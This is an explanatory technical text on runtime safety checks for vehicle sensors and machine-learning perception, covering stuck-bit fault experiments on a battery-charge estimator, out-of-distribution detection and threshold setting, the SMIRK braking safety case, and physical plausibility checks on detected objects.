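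A one-byte counter restarts at 0 after 255, so if exactly 256 messages are lost, the next one appears to directly follow the last one received. With a message every 10 milliseconds, this would be a gap of about 2.6 seconds, which a time limit catches. The protection works fully only for messages sent at regular intervals, because otherwise the receiver has no expected arrival time to check against. It also cannot detect a frozen sensor, since the control unit increments the counter even if the sensor has delivered the same measurement for a minute. The age check should therefore use the time of measurement, not the time of transmission.

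Two redundant sensors can show that one is wrong, but not which one. A third allows a majority vote. The comparison also has to allow for timing, because measurements typically arrive at different rates and with different delays, as *Adaptive Fault Detection exploiting Redundancy with Uncertainties in Space and Time* (2019) notes. The paper's example is the drivetrain of an electric car, which has sensors from the battery to the wheels. Software can calculate the car's speed from the motor or the wheels. If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared and one reading is 100 milliseconds older than the other, the two speeds differ by about 2 km/h even though both sensors work.

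A physical relation can replace a second sensor. When the current drawn from a cell rises, its voltage falls by roughly the change in current times the cell's internal resistance. With an assumed resistance of 25 milliohms, a rise of 10 A should lower the voltage by 0.25 V. If the voltage stays the same, one of the two signals is wrong or the cell has changed.

Such a comparison can sometimes estimate the error as well as detect it. *Efficient Fault Diagnosis in Lithium-Ion Battery Packs* (2025) simulated a battery pack in which one module's voltage sensor was off by 1 V. By comparing two modules that should behave alike, the method estimated the size of the fault and still calculated charge and temperature accurately. The method assumes that few faults occur at the same time.

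### The battery-charge experiment

Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, ran their stuck-bit experiment on a trained network from *Li-Ion Batteries State-of-Charge Estimation Using Deep LSTM* (Wong, Bosello and colleagues, 2021). The network has two layers of 256 memory cells, which carry information from one time step to the next, followed by three ordinary layers. It estimates the remaining charge from 300 successive measurements of voltage, current and temperature, taken ten times a second. It therefore produces a new estimate every 30 seconds, independent of the previous one. With undisturbed data at 25 °C, Wong and colleagues measured a mean error of 1.17 percentage points.

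The measurements come from Kollmeyer, Vidal and colleagues (2020), in *LG 18650HG2 Li-ion Battery Data*. They tested one new 3 ampere-hour cell in a thermal chamber, using discharge patterns from driving cycles. Wong and colleagues trained the network on six mixed cycles at each of three temperatures (0, 10 and 25 °C).

Before the network reads a measurement, software rescales it to between 0 and 1. The computer stores the result as a 64-bit number. Bit 1 is the sign, bits 2 to 12 are the exponent, which sets the order of magnitude, and the rest are the digits. Skoglund and colleagues created 372 faults by holding each of bits 3 to 64 in each of the three signals at 0 or 1, one bit at a time, from the start of a discharge. They left out the first two bits because the resulting numbers could be large enough to cause errors in the program.

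Voltage faults did the most damage, followed by current faults and then temperature faults. Faults in the digits had less effect the closer they were to the end of the number. When bits were stuck at 1, only exponent bits 11 and 12 had any effect, because bits 3 to 10 were already 1 for every value in the test.

When bits were stuck at 0, the early exponent bits did the most damage, because clearing one of them turns any scaled value into practically zero. Temperature faults corrupted the data most because the scaled temperature stayed close to 1 throughout the discharge, while voltage and current fell from near 1 to below 0.5. The temperature faults still had only a small effect on the estimates, which Skoglund and colleagues suggest is due to how the network weights its inputs internally.

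The error also depended on the battery's charge. With bit 11 of the voltage stuck at 1, the estimates deviated significantly only below about 44% charge, where the scaled voltage drops below 0.5. A test that stopped at half charge would have missed the fault.

The experiment does not show which faults make the estimate too low, because Skoglund and colleagues report the size of the errors but not their direction. They say a low estimate leads to the worst outcome, since the charger may then overcharge the battery until it releases gas into the passenger compartment. Their data also cover only discharging, although they believe the results are illustrative for charging too.

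### Which checks would catch a stuck bit

Skoglund and colleagues did not run any checks on these faults, but the effect of a range check from 0 to 1 can be worked out from the number format. The calculations below are not from the study. Clearing a bit in a positive number can make it smaller but never negative, so a value between 0 and 1 stays in that range when any bit is stuck at 0. The range check would therefore miss all of these faults, including the ones that reduce the voltage to practically zero. A stuck-value check would catch the near-zero faults because the signal no longer moves.

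A bit stuck at 1 can push the value out of range. Bit 11 adds 2 to the exponent, so changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by four.

| Correct scaled value | Value with bit 11 stuck at 1 | Range check from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Passes; value is correct |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | Rejects |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Passes; value is wrong |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Passes; value is correct |

The fault has no effect on the values 0.6 and 0.1 because bit 11 is already 1 in both. Skoglund and colleagues write that the bit is 0 for all values below 0.5, but it is 1 between about 0.03 and 0.125. This probably did not affect their results, since the values in their test seem to have stayed above that range.

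If the true value falls slowly from 0.6 to 0.2, the faulty reading jumps from 0.5 to 2.0 when the true value passes 0.5, and the range check raises an alarm. When the true value reaches 0.25, the faulty reading drops smoothly below 1.0 and the alarm stops, although the reading is still four times too high. Software that then clears the fault would start using the faulty readings again. A rate check would have caught the jump at 0.5, and would also catch a jump from 0.2 to 0.8 if the bit failed during driving. If the bit was already stuck when the car started, at a true value of 0.2, there is no jump, and only a comparison with another signal can reveal the error.

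A check can miss a fault if it reads a different copy of the signal than the network does. Skoglund and colleagues corrupted the scaled values that the network reads, which resembles a memory fault more than a broken sensor. Their proposed monitor takes its own voltage and temperature signals, so if a bit is stuck only in the network's copy of the voltage, the monitor's copy is correct and passes every check. AUTOSAR's *Explanation of Error Handling on Application Level* calls errors "asymmetric" when receivers get different values, and notes that only components that exchange their values can detect them. The monitor therefore has to check the network's copy or compare it with its own.

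### How tolerance and noise set the threshold

A threshold for comparing two sensors can reject healthy ones if it is tighter than their combined tolerance. The test channel Kollmeyer and colleagues used was accurate to 0.1% of full scale, which is 5 millivolts on its 5 V range and 75 milliamperes on its 75 A range. Two such voltage channels can differ by 10 millivolts while both meet their specification, so the threshold for comparing them has to be at least 10 millivolts.

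A check against a physical relation also depends on how well engineers know the relation. In the example with a 10 A rise, the voltage readings before and after the rise can contribute 10 millivolts of error, and the two current readings about 4 millivolts. If the internal resistance is uncertain by 20%, this adds another 50, for a total of 64 millivolts. A better estimate of the resistance would therefore reduce the threshold much more than a better sensor would, but resistance changes with temperature and age. In *Cylindrical Battery Fault Detection under Extreme Fast Charging* (2021), false alarms appeared once one parameter of the electrochemical model was uncertain by more than 10%, or one parameter of the temperature model by more than 20%.

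Tolerances also limit how many cells one comparison can cover. If the scaled range of 0 to 1 corresponds to 2.8 to 4.2 V, the undetected change from 0.2 to 0.8 is an error of 0.84 V in one cell. Software could compare the sum of 96 cell voltages with a separate measurement of the whole pack, at about 350 V. If that measurement is accurate to 0.5%, its tolerance alone is 1.7 V, which hides the fault. For a module of 12 cells, the tolerance including the cell sensors is about 0.28 V, which is smaller than the fault, so the comparison can detect it.

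Noise, which engineers usually express as a standard deviation, adds to the tolerance. *Individual Cell Fault Detection for Parallel-Connected Battery Cells* (Song, Pinto Delgado and colleagues, 2020) sets its limits at two standard deviations of the resistance expected from groups of fresh and aged cells. In simulations, this balanced false alarms and missed detections well. The same limit would be far too tight for single readings taken ten times a second. The next table assumes that the noise follows a bell curve and the readings are independent.

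| Threshold in standard deviations | False alarms per hour if one reading suffices | False alarms per hour if three in a row are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,600 | about 3 |
| 3 | about 97 | 0.0007 |
| 4 | about 2 | practically none |

Real noise, such as interference from the motor, can last for several readings, so requiring three in a row helps less than the table suggests. Waiting for three readings also takes time, and both detection and reaction have to fit into what AUTOSAR calls the "fault tolerant time interval", the longest time a fault can be active before a hazard occurs. A failed checksum is easier to act on, because it involves no threshold and is rarely a false alarm. AUTOSAR therefore considers a stricter reaction appropriate and requires a limit on how many checksum errors the receiver tolerates.

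A wider threshold misses more faults. If the threshold is four standard deviations, an offset of the same size exceeds it in only about half of all readings, and a smaller one usually passes. *BattBee* (2025), a method for detecting short circuits inside cells, calculates several candidate thresholds and uses the largest, which the paper calls conservative because it reduces false alarms. But the largest threshold is also the most likely to miss a fault, which makes it the least cautious choice in that respect for a check meant to prevent battery fires.

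The share of failures that a check detects is its diagnostic coverage. *Calculation of Failure Detection Probability on Safety Mechanisms of Correlated Sensor Signals* derives it for pairs of redundant sensors from statistical distributions of their possible failures. The result depends heavily on the assumed distribution. A threshold of 64 millivolts detects 87% of faulty offsets if they are spread evenly between 0 and 500 millivolts, but 36% if they are spread evenly between 0 and 100 millivolts.

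The AI estimator behaves like a sensor, and Skoglund and colleagues assign it the same failure modes. Software can therefore check its output too, for instance by comparing the change between two estimates with the charge that has flowed through the current sensor. But the estimator's error limits this check. Wong and colleagues report a root-mean-square error of 1.57 percentage points at 25 °C. If successive errors are independent, the difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, and a threshold of four standard deviations misses any jump smaller than about 9 points. The estimate also appears only every 30 seconds, while a check on the inputs can respond within a few tenths of a second.

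### Common causes that defeat a cross-check

Comparing two signals helps only if the same event cannot corrupt both. The battery monitor proposed by Skoglund and colleagues reads voltage and temperature, as does the AI estimator it supervises. Suppose a cell has reached 4.25 V, above its charging limit of 4.20 V, but the voltage sensor reads 0.10 V too low. Both the estimator and the monitor receive 4.15 V, so the estimator may underestimate the charge and the monitor allows charging to continue. The temperature signal may still reveal the problem, but perhaps only after the cell has started to heat up.

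*A Roadmap Towards Resilient Internet of Things for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) notes that majority voting among three copies of a component assumes that only one fails at a time. If two of three sensors share a faulty reference voltage, they outvote the correct one.

Parts sold as redundant can still fail from a shared cause. Texas Instruments (2023) describes a magnetic position sensor with two identical chips in one package as "fully-redundant". The second chip protects against a random failure in the first. But both measure the field of the same magnet, so if the magnet moves or weakens, both can give the same wrong position. Because the chips are identical, a design error would also affect both.

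Even if only a small share of sensor failures have a common cause, they can account for most of the risk that two sensors fail together. Suppose each of two sensors fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. If 1% of failures affect both sensors at once, the chance rises to about one in ten million, a thousand times higher. Improving either sensor's accuracy would not change this. Separate power supplies, reference voltages and wiring would reduce the chance of a shared failure, as would sensors that work on different physical principles.

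For the battery, a current sensor offers such a difference. Software can add up the current that flows into the cell and stop charging when the total reaches the cell's capacity, regardless of the voltage reading. But this count drifts. An offset of 75 milliamperes, the tolerance of the laboratory channel, adds up to 2.5% of a 3 ampere-hour cell's capacity in one hour. The software therefore has to correct the count from time to time, commonly with the voltage of the resting cell. If that voltage comes from the same sensor, the sensor's offset again affects both sides of the comparison, so the correction needs a voltage measurement with its own reference.

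## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A camera usually delivers each pixel as a number from 0 to 255, and every value in that range is valid, so a range check finds almost nothing wrong with any image. If software shuffled the pixels of a street scene at random, each value would stay in range and the average brightness would not change, but the picture would be noise. The range check would miss this because it tests each value separately and ignores how the pixels are arranged. A rate check does no better, because a pixel can jump from black to white when the edge of a passing lorry crosses it. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, has the same problem. A point 30 metres ahead is a valid measurement whether it belongs to a car, a fallen tree or a cloud of spray.

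Engineers call an input that is unlike the training data "out-of-distribution". An overturned lorry or a flooded street may be such an input for a network trained on ordinary traffic, and the network will still produce an answer. Pavlitska and colleagues assign a high risk rating to perception failures caused by objects not seen in training. They list detecting unfamiliar inputs and using more varied training data as countermeasures. Software can check whether an image is technically usable and whether its content resembles the training images.

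### Image-quality checks

The simplest checks measure one property of the image and compare it with a limit.

| Problem | What the software measures | What can cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Average brightness, or the share of pixels near 0 | A black lorry directly ahead |
| Blur | Strength of the brightness steps between neighbouring pixels | A plain wall or an empty sky |
| Noise | Random variation within smooth areas | Gravel or leaves |
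| Dead pixels | Pixels that keep their value while the car moves | The car's own bonnet |
| Blocked lens | Regions that keep their pattern while the car moves | The bonnet, or a clear sky |

The last two apply the stuck-value check to pixels, so they work only while the car is moving. Engineers can exclude the bonnet from them, since it always occupies the same pixels. To detect a blocked lens, the software has to check parts of the image separately, because a lump of dirt that covers 2% of the image can hide a stop sign but hardly changes the average brightness. If the software divides the image into 48 tiles, the same lump fills about one of them. For lidar, the software can count the returned points and how many of them lie within a metre or two of the sensor, where spray and dirt tend to show up. An open road under an empty sky also returns few points, so a low count alone is ambiguous.

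Limits for such checks can come from the training data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, set limits this way for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They measured four properties in each of 6,410 training images: brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which is higher when pixel values are more varied. They fitted a curve to the distribution of each property and rejected any image with an extreme value, for instance in the outermost 1%.

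Even if such a check cut off 1% at each end of all four distributions, it would reject at most 8% of the training images. On 2,212 test images of other runways, it rejected 19%. Some of these images lay outside the specified flight conditions, which may explain part of the difference. But the training images showed only 22 runways and the test images showed 79, so the limits probably fit those 22 runways better than runways in general. A carmaker that derives brightness limits from drives in a few cities should likewise expect more rejections in other cities.

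The check also missed some kinds of damage. When Dario and colleagues simulated a medium degree of frosted blur, the network made an error on 38.6% of the images. The check correctly stopped only 6.0% of all images and let through another 32.7% on which the network made an error. Four averages over a whole image are evidently too coarse to detect this kind of blur.

### Three ways to score unfamiliar content

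A sharp, well-lit image can still show something unlike the training data. Detecting this requires a score for how far the image is from that data. Most methods compute the score from a second network that reconstructs the image, the model's internal values, or the model's confidence in its answer.

The second network is an autoencoder, which copies its input to its output through a narrow middle layer. Because the middle layer holds far fewer numbers than the image, the autoencoder has to learn what training images have in common. During driving, it compresses each image and rebuilds it. The score is the mean squared difference between the original pixel values x and the rebuilt values x′:

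score = (1/n) × Σ (x − x′)²

Familiar images are reconstructed nearly unchanged, so they score lower than unfamiliar ones, which the reconstruction usually distorts. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a score of 0.004 corresponds to a typical error of about 6% of full brightness per pixel.

Averaging the error over the whole image can hide a small object. If something unfamiliar fills 1% of the image and the autoencoder gets each of its pixels wrong by 0.5, the object adds only 0.0025 to the mean squared error. Scoring a crop around the object solves this, but another component must find the object first. An unfamiliar image that is easy to reconstruct, such as a uniform grey surface, may also score low.

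A different score uses the model's internal values, called features. A neural network turns an image into successive lists of numbers, and in the later layers similar objects tend to produce similar lists. The developers run the training images through the trained network, record the features of one late layer, and calculate the mean and spread of each feature. During driving, the software measures how far a new image's features are from those means, in units of the spread.

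Suppose one feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A new image with the values 4 and 6 is four standard deviations from the mean in the first feature and half a standard deviation in the second. The combined distance is √(4² + 0.5²), or about 4.03. The Mahalanobis distance, a common choice, also corrects for features that rise and fall together. A simpler method applies a range check to features instead of pixels. It stores the lowest and highest value of each feature in the training data and rejects any image with a value outside these limits.

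Feature scores take little computing time because the network calculates the features anyway. But they can only detect differences that the features capture. If training has made the features insensitive to the road surface, a snow-covered road may produce the same features as a dry one.

The third score comes from the model's confidence. A classifier calculates one number per class and converts these into shares that add up to 100%. With the numbers 2, 1 and 0 for three classes, the top class gets 67%. Software can reject an answer if the top share is too low. But the conversion uses only the differences between the numbers, so 12, 11 and 10 also give 67%. The energy score also reflects their overall size. It is the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, which is 2.4 in the first case and 12.4 in the second. A low value suggests there is little evidence for any class.

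Developers can also run the network several times with randomly chosen parts switched off (Monte Carlo dropout), or train several networks, and treat disagreement between the answers as a sign of uncertainty. This multiplies the computing time, and the networks may all make the same mistake with high confidence, particularly if they were trained on the same images. Someone who deliberately manipulates the sensors or the scene can evade any of these checks, so such attacks need their own security analysis.

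### Setting the threshold

Each score needs a threshold above which the software rejects the image (for confidence and energy, below which). In a physical check, engineers can calculate it from tolerances. Here it has to come from data. A team collects a set of acceptable images that it did not use for training and a set of unfamiliar ones, calculates all the scores and counts the errors for several thresholds. The counts in this example are invented:

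| Threshold | Unfamiliar images accepted (of 500) | Acceptable images rejected (of 10,000) | False alarms per hour at 10 frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 10 | 500 | 1,800 |
| 0.004 | 50 | 100 | 360 |
| 0.008 | 150 | 10 | 36 |
| 0.012 | 300 | 1 | about 4 |

The second column shows the missed detections and the third the false alarms. Going from 0.004 to 0.008 removes nine out of ten false alarms but triples the missed detections. At ten frames per second a car records 36,000 frames an hour, so a false alarm rate of 1% means 360 false alarms an hour. At 30 frames per second, the last column triples.

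In practice, false alarms come in clusters. An unusual bridge may trigger the check in 20 consecutive frames, so 360 rejected frames an hour might be 18 events. Requiring three alarms in a row therefore helps much less than it does against random sensor noise. Genuine alarms are also rare. If one frame in 10,000 shows something unfamiliar, a check with a threshold of 0.004 detects about three such frames an hour, among some 360 false alarms.

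Some common ways of choosing the threshold ignore this. One is to maximise Youden's J, the share of unfamiliar images detected minus the share of acceptable images rejected. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets its braking thresholds this way. In the table, this rule selects a threshold of 0.002, where J is 98% minus 5% and there are 1,800 false alarms an hour. The rule gives both error rates equal weight, which may suit that paper's test set, where about half of the samples end in a collision, but not ordinary traffic.

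A safer method is to set the tolerable false alarm rate first and then measure what share of abnormal inputs the check still detects. *RAPT* (2026), which tests such checks on humanoid robots, allows a false alarm in 0.5% of episodes and reports the share of abnormal cases detected at that rate. For a car, an episode could be a one-hour journey. At 10 frames per second, one false alarm in 200 journeys would be one in 7.2 million frames.

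A set of 10,000 images is too small to confirm such a rate, or even a rate of one false alarm an hour. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one frame in 36,000 triggers a false alarm, a team would need to test about 108,000 acceptable images and get no false alarms. The images would also have to be independent, which consecutive frames are not.

### The SMIRK pedestrian-braking case

The safety case for SMIRK, the simulated emergency braking system, is an early published example of an autoencoder check with a stated threshold and full test counts. The check runs only when the detector has found a pedestrian less than four seconds from a collision. Running so rarely keeps it from raising hundreds of alarms an hour, but each false alarm cancels braking for a real person.

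According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, the middle layer of the autoencoder holds 1,024 numbers and compresses the input by 96.66%, which implies an input of about 30,700 numbers. A colour image from SMIRK's camera has 1.08 million, so the autoencoder probably works on a crop or a reduced copy. The developers rejected images with a score above 0.004. They switched the check off for objects closer than 10 metres, where its results were highly unreliable.

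The team chose a threshold of 0.004 because it rejects roughly as many validation images as there were outliers among them, which makes the numbers of false alarms and missed detections roughly equal. The threshold therefore depends on how many outliers the team happens to have. With twice as many, it would be lower and the check would reject more pedestrians.

The developers generated all images in a simulator and used different figures in each of the three data sets. The training set contained a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual, a businessman and a cylinder. The first test set had a different man and woman, with spheres and cones as false pedestrians. The final verification set, which a separate team used for testing, contained a businesswoman, a child, a road worker, cubes and pyramids. The next table gives the verification results for distances up to 80 metres, based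 on 158,066 images.

| | Object detector alone | With the autoencoder check |
|---|---|---|
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |
| Sequences of five frames with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The check reduced the rate of false detections from above the system's limit of 0.1 per hundred images to 0.015. It rejected every cube and pyramid, so the 23 remaining false detections were poorly fitting boxes around real pedestrians, for whom braking would be right. But it also rejected 2,762 images in which the detector had correctly found a pedestrian, nine for every false detection it removed. On the first test set, the check had caused only 20 extra misses.

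In the published breakdown by type of pedestrian, the road worker accounts for 2,546 rejections, the child for 203 and the businesswoman for 13, all within 50 metres. Each appears in about 29,000 images at that range, so the check rejected about 9% of the road worker's images. The average over all three was 3.2%, so the system still met its limit of 7%. The safety case looks more closely at children, whose results were worst over all distances, but does not mention the road worker's results. He probably resembled the training images least, since nobody in them was dressed for roadworks.

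The safety case also overstates the result for sequences. The requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of sequences, but the measured rate was 2.3%. The safety case records the requirement as met because its results section applies a limit of 3%.

The developers then tested the whole system in the simulator, in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a geometric shape. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity for every pedestrian but still hit two, who started only 15 and 20 metres ahead of the car. It never braked for a shape. These tests do not contradict the image results, because the road worker appeared in only four scenarios, and a 9% rejection rate would often produce no failure in four attempts. The rejection rate matters most below about 45 km/h, because the car is then already within 50 metres of a standing pedestrian when the check first runs, and the first rejection is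 final.

Another lesson in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* is that simulated data particularly weaken the value of negative examples. A plain cube on an empty country road is easy to tell from a person, and nothing in the tests resembles the objects that might fool a real system, such as a scarecrow, a statue or a coat on a stand.

### Tests on cars and driving software in 2025 and 2026

Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, tested a check of this kind on a real car, a Volkswagen ID.3 with cameras and lidar on its roof. They drove it towards a person lying on the ground in a car park. The training data included pedestrians but none lying down. The check, which used only the front camera, flagged the person as an anomaly, the car made an emergency stop, and the system recorded the scene. After the researchers retrained the perception network with the recording, it recognised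 the person and the check raised no alarm.

The experiment shows that the whole chain from camera to brakes can work in a real vehicle. It does not show how often, because the researchers describe the test as qualitative and give no error rates. They repeated the scene they had used for retraining, so the second run provides little evidence about a different person in a different posture. The method also carries a risk, because once a scene is in the training data, the check accepts similar scenes whether or not the network handles them correctly. Developers should therefore confirm that the network has learned the new scene before they update the check.

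*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* compares several warning scores for UniAD, a driving model that plans a path from camera images, in simulated near-collision scenarios. A collision followed in 50.4% of the samples, so a random score would have an average precision of about 50%. Monte Carlo dropout did no better, at 50.5%. A Gaussian mixture, a statistical model of how probable a sample is, reached 77.7%. The best monitor, trained to predict the driving model's error, reached 88.5%.

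The comparison covers one driving model and one set of scenarios, so dropout may still be useful elsewhere. But it is a clear reason to test a model's uncertainty on actual failures before using it as a safety check. The learned monitor did better but, unlike the three kinds of score described earlier, it needs examples of situations in which the driving model did badly.

Autoencoders remain in use, partly as a baseline for newer methods. *EvoEye* (2026) compares its monitor for the Apollo driving software with an autoencoder trained only on frames from collision-free drives. A high score from this autoencoder therefore indicates that a scene differs from those in collision-free drives, not just from the network's training images.

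The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls for checks that detect gradual shifts across many inputs as well as single unusual ones. If a city replaces its street lamps, each image may look acceptable on its own even though the images on average have moved away from the training data. Developers may respond by retraining the network and the check and revising the safety case.

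### Familiar inputs with wrong outputs

All the scores for unfamiliar content rest on the assumption that a network is reliable on familiar inputs and unreliable on others. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, arguing that safety depends on whether the output is wrong. They call the set of inputs that a network handles correctly its model scope, which differs from the training distribution. The check raises a false alarm when the network is right about an unfamiliar image, and it accepts a dangerous output when the network is wrong about a familiar one.

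They also point out that nobody can say exactly where unfamiliar inputs begin. In one of their examples, a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes is right for 93.7% of the originals. When they brighten the images in three steps, its accuracy falls to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Rejecting the images from the first step would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one, but accepting them would mean that nearly 20% of the answers are wrong.

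To test the objection, Guérin and colleagues used their knowledge of each image's origin to simulate a perfect check, which recognised every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one. They used two network designs and 27 sets of unfamiliar images, made up of new classes of object, altered images and deliberately manipulated ones. For new classes, the perfect check stopped a median of less than 93% of the networks' errors, and it stopped fewer for the other two types. It also rejected many altered images that the networks had classified correctly.

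The 93% depends on the share of unfamiliar images in the test, and the figure could be far lower on the road. If the network above, which is wrong about 6.3% of familiar images, is always wrong about new classes, then a test with 10,000 images of each kind produces 630 errors on familiar images and 10,000 on new ones, and the perfect check stops 94% of all errors. If only one image in a hundred shows a new class, the same network makes about 624 errors on familiar images and 100 on new ones in 10,000 images, and the perfect check stops 14% of them.

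Guérin and colleagues still recommend using the same scores, but judging them by how many of the network's errors they stop, with unfamiliar images included in the test. The ranking of the six methods they compared changed with the measure used. They also recommend setting up the check without the training images that the network gets wrong. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. A method that stores the lowest and highest feature values has to widen its limits to include such images. Without them, it stopped 77% of errors instead of 75%, and about the same share of its alarms were justified.

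*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies a similar standard to a monitor that learns the conditions under which perception fails. It counts every undetected perception error against the system and expects the monitor to intervene only when necessary. It also assumes that a separate monitor recognises when the car leaves its operational design domain, so the learned monitor does not replace that check.

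Dario and colleagues, including Guérin, measured how well three checks work in series for the runway network. One compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the specified range, another used the four image properties, and the last applied limits, derived only from correct detections, to the network's internal features. The figures are per 1,000 unaltered test images, of which the network got 202 wrong.

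| Check | Wrong results stopped | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 46 | 159 |
| Image properties | 41 | 150 |
| Internal features | 40 | 66 |
| All three | 97 | 311 |

The three checks mostly stop different errors, since the numbers they stop separately add up to 127 and together they stop 97. The combination still lets through more than half of the errors, and the system loses 39% of its correct results. Dario and colleagues conclude that this availability is too low for safety-critical use.

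The feature check looks best in the table because it rejects the fewest correct results, but it missed most errors on the noisiest images. The network was wrong about 816 of 1,000 images at the highest noise level, and the feature check stopped 47 of these errors, probably because the noise had distorted the features it relies on. The check on image properties stopped all 816, but only by rejecting every image. It does not take into account how well the network handles the input, so in light fog it rejected 311 correct results to stop 89 wrong ones.

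These results support Guérin's objection as far as measurement is concerned, but they also give a reason to keep checking for unfamiliar inputs. A check that looks for signs of error inside the network can fail together with the network. Another reason, which error counts do not capture, is that a correct answer in untested conditions does not show that the next answer will be correct. Rejecting inputs from such conditions keeps the car within the tested range, as the haze limit does. If the network performs well in light fog, the developers can test it there, add those conditions to the permitted input space and refit the check to accept them.

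A team can therefore write two requirements, with separate test data for each. For the stop-sign detector they might read as follows, with illustrative figures:

> Inside the permitted input space, the input check shall reject at least half of the frames in which the detector misses a stop sign within 80 metres, and at most 2% of the frames in which the detector finds one. Outside that space, the input check shall reject at least 99% of frames in each condition on the agreed list.

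The 2% comes from the earlier division of the allowance for misses between the detector and the check. It is demanding, since the image-property check for runways rejected 150 of 798 correct results, or 19%. The second requirement depends on the list, which might include snow, flooded roads, people lying down and animals. The check has to meet the limit for each one separately, so that good results for snow cannot make up for poor ones for people lying down. The check is not tested on conditions that nobody thought of, so it may not reach 99% for those.

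## Checking detected objects for physical plausibility

A perception model turns each image or lidar scan into a list of objects, usually with a class, position and size for each. Software that tracks the objects over several frames adds their speed. Unlike pixels, these quantities have physical limits that engineers can check with formulas, as they do for sensor signals. For example, a car cannot float above the road, and a pedestrian cannot run at 100 km/h.

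### The checks and their limits

In the table, z is the height of the centre of the object's box, h is the height of the box, and g is the height of the road below it. The letter s stands for the distance an object moves in the time Δt, v for its speed, x for a position and σ for the standard deviation of a position measurement. The limits are illustrative.

| Check | Condition | Example of a limit |
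|---|---|---|
| Size | Length, width and height lie within the range for the class | Car: 2.5 to 6 m long |
| Ground contact | abs(z − h/2 − g) ≤ d | d = 0.7 m |
| Speed | s ≤ v_max × Δt + 4 × √2 × σ | Pedestrian: v_max = 10 m/s |
| Acceleration | abs(v₂ − v₁) / Δt ≤ a_max, plus an allowance for noise | Car: a_max = 10 m/s² |
| Persistence | Detected in at least n of the last m frames | 3 of 5 |
| Map | Distance to the nearest road ≤ D | Car: D = 3.5 m |
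| Second sensor | abs(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 4 × √(σ₁² + σ₂²) | Camera and radar at 40 m: 6 m |

A size range removes a "car" that is 1 m long, but it can also remove real objects in unusual positions. A person lying on the road, as in the car-park test by Aslam and colleagues, is perhaps 0.3 m high, so a minimum height for pedestrians would remove them. The check is also circular if the software calculates a pedestrian's distance by assuming a height of 1.7 m. An object's height in pixels equals the camera's focal length times the real height, divided by the distance, so calculating the height from that distance always gives 1.7 m, and the check always passes. The distance has to come from another source, such as lidar.

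Some rules compare an object with its neighbours. *3D Bounding Box Estimation for Autonomous Vehicles by Cascaded Geometric Constraints* (2019) treats a detection as false if the objects to its left and right in the image are both at a very different distance. This is risky for a safety function, because the rule would treat a pedestrian who steps out 10 m ahead of the car, between vehicles parked 40 m away, as a false detection.

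In *Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization*, Vivekanandan, Maier and Zöllner (2022) check whether a detected car rests on the ground. They fit a plane to the lidar points on the road and square the gap between this plane and the bottom of the car. A second term, (1 − cos θ)², measures the car's tilt, where θ is the angle between its vertical axis and the perpendicular to the road. They classify the detection as false if the resulting value exceeds 0.5. Taken alone, the first term allows a gap of up to 0.71 m, which is reasonable, but the second allows a tilt of up to 73 degrees, which is not. Separate limits in metres and degrees would have made the tilt problem obvious.

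The plane also causes errors on hills. If the road starts to climb at 4% 10 m ahead, a real car 30 m away stands 0.8 m above the extended plane, and the check rejects it. Vivekanandan and colleagues check only cars within 30 m ahead or behind, which keeps this error small on most roads.

### A pedestrian who moves 3 m in a tenth of a second

Suppose a tracker, the software that links detections of the same object across frames, places a pedestrian 3 m from where they were 0.1 seconds earlier. The pedestrian would have had to move at 30 m/s, and few people can run faster than 10 m/s.

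A simple limit of 10 m/s would be wrong, however, because the measured positions contain noise. If each position has a standard deviation of 0.3 m, the difference between two has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.3, or 0.42 m, which gives a speed error of 4.2 m/s over 0.1 seconds. The limit would therefore reject a stationary pedestrian in almost 2% of frames. With an allowance of four standard deviations, the pedestrian may move 1.0 + 1.7 = 2.7 m between frames, so the software narrowly rejects the 3 m jump. At longer range, where the standard deviation of each position might be 0.5 m, the limit rises to 3.8 m and the software accepts the same jump.

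Comparing positions 0.5 seconds apart lowers the maximum permitted speed to 13.4 m/s (6.7 m of movement), which is much closer to what a person can do. But a single 3 m jump averages only 6 m/s over this period and passes, so the software should check both intervals. It also has to subtract the car's own movement. At 50 km/h the car covers 1.4 m per frame, so without this correction a person standing ahead appears to approach at 14 m/s.

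Noise affects acceleration far more. When acceleration is calculated from three positions 0.1 seconds apart, the noise in the result has a standard deviation of about 73 m/s², many times the acceleration any road user can achieve. With positions one second apart, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 m/s², and the check becomes useful.

When a pedestrian's track fails the speed check, the software should reject the calculated movement but not necessarily the pedestrian. The tracker may have linked detections of two different people, in which case deleting the track would remove a real person from the list of detected objects. It is safer to end the track and keep the latest position as a new object with unknown speed.

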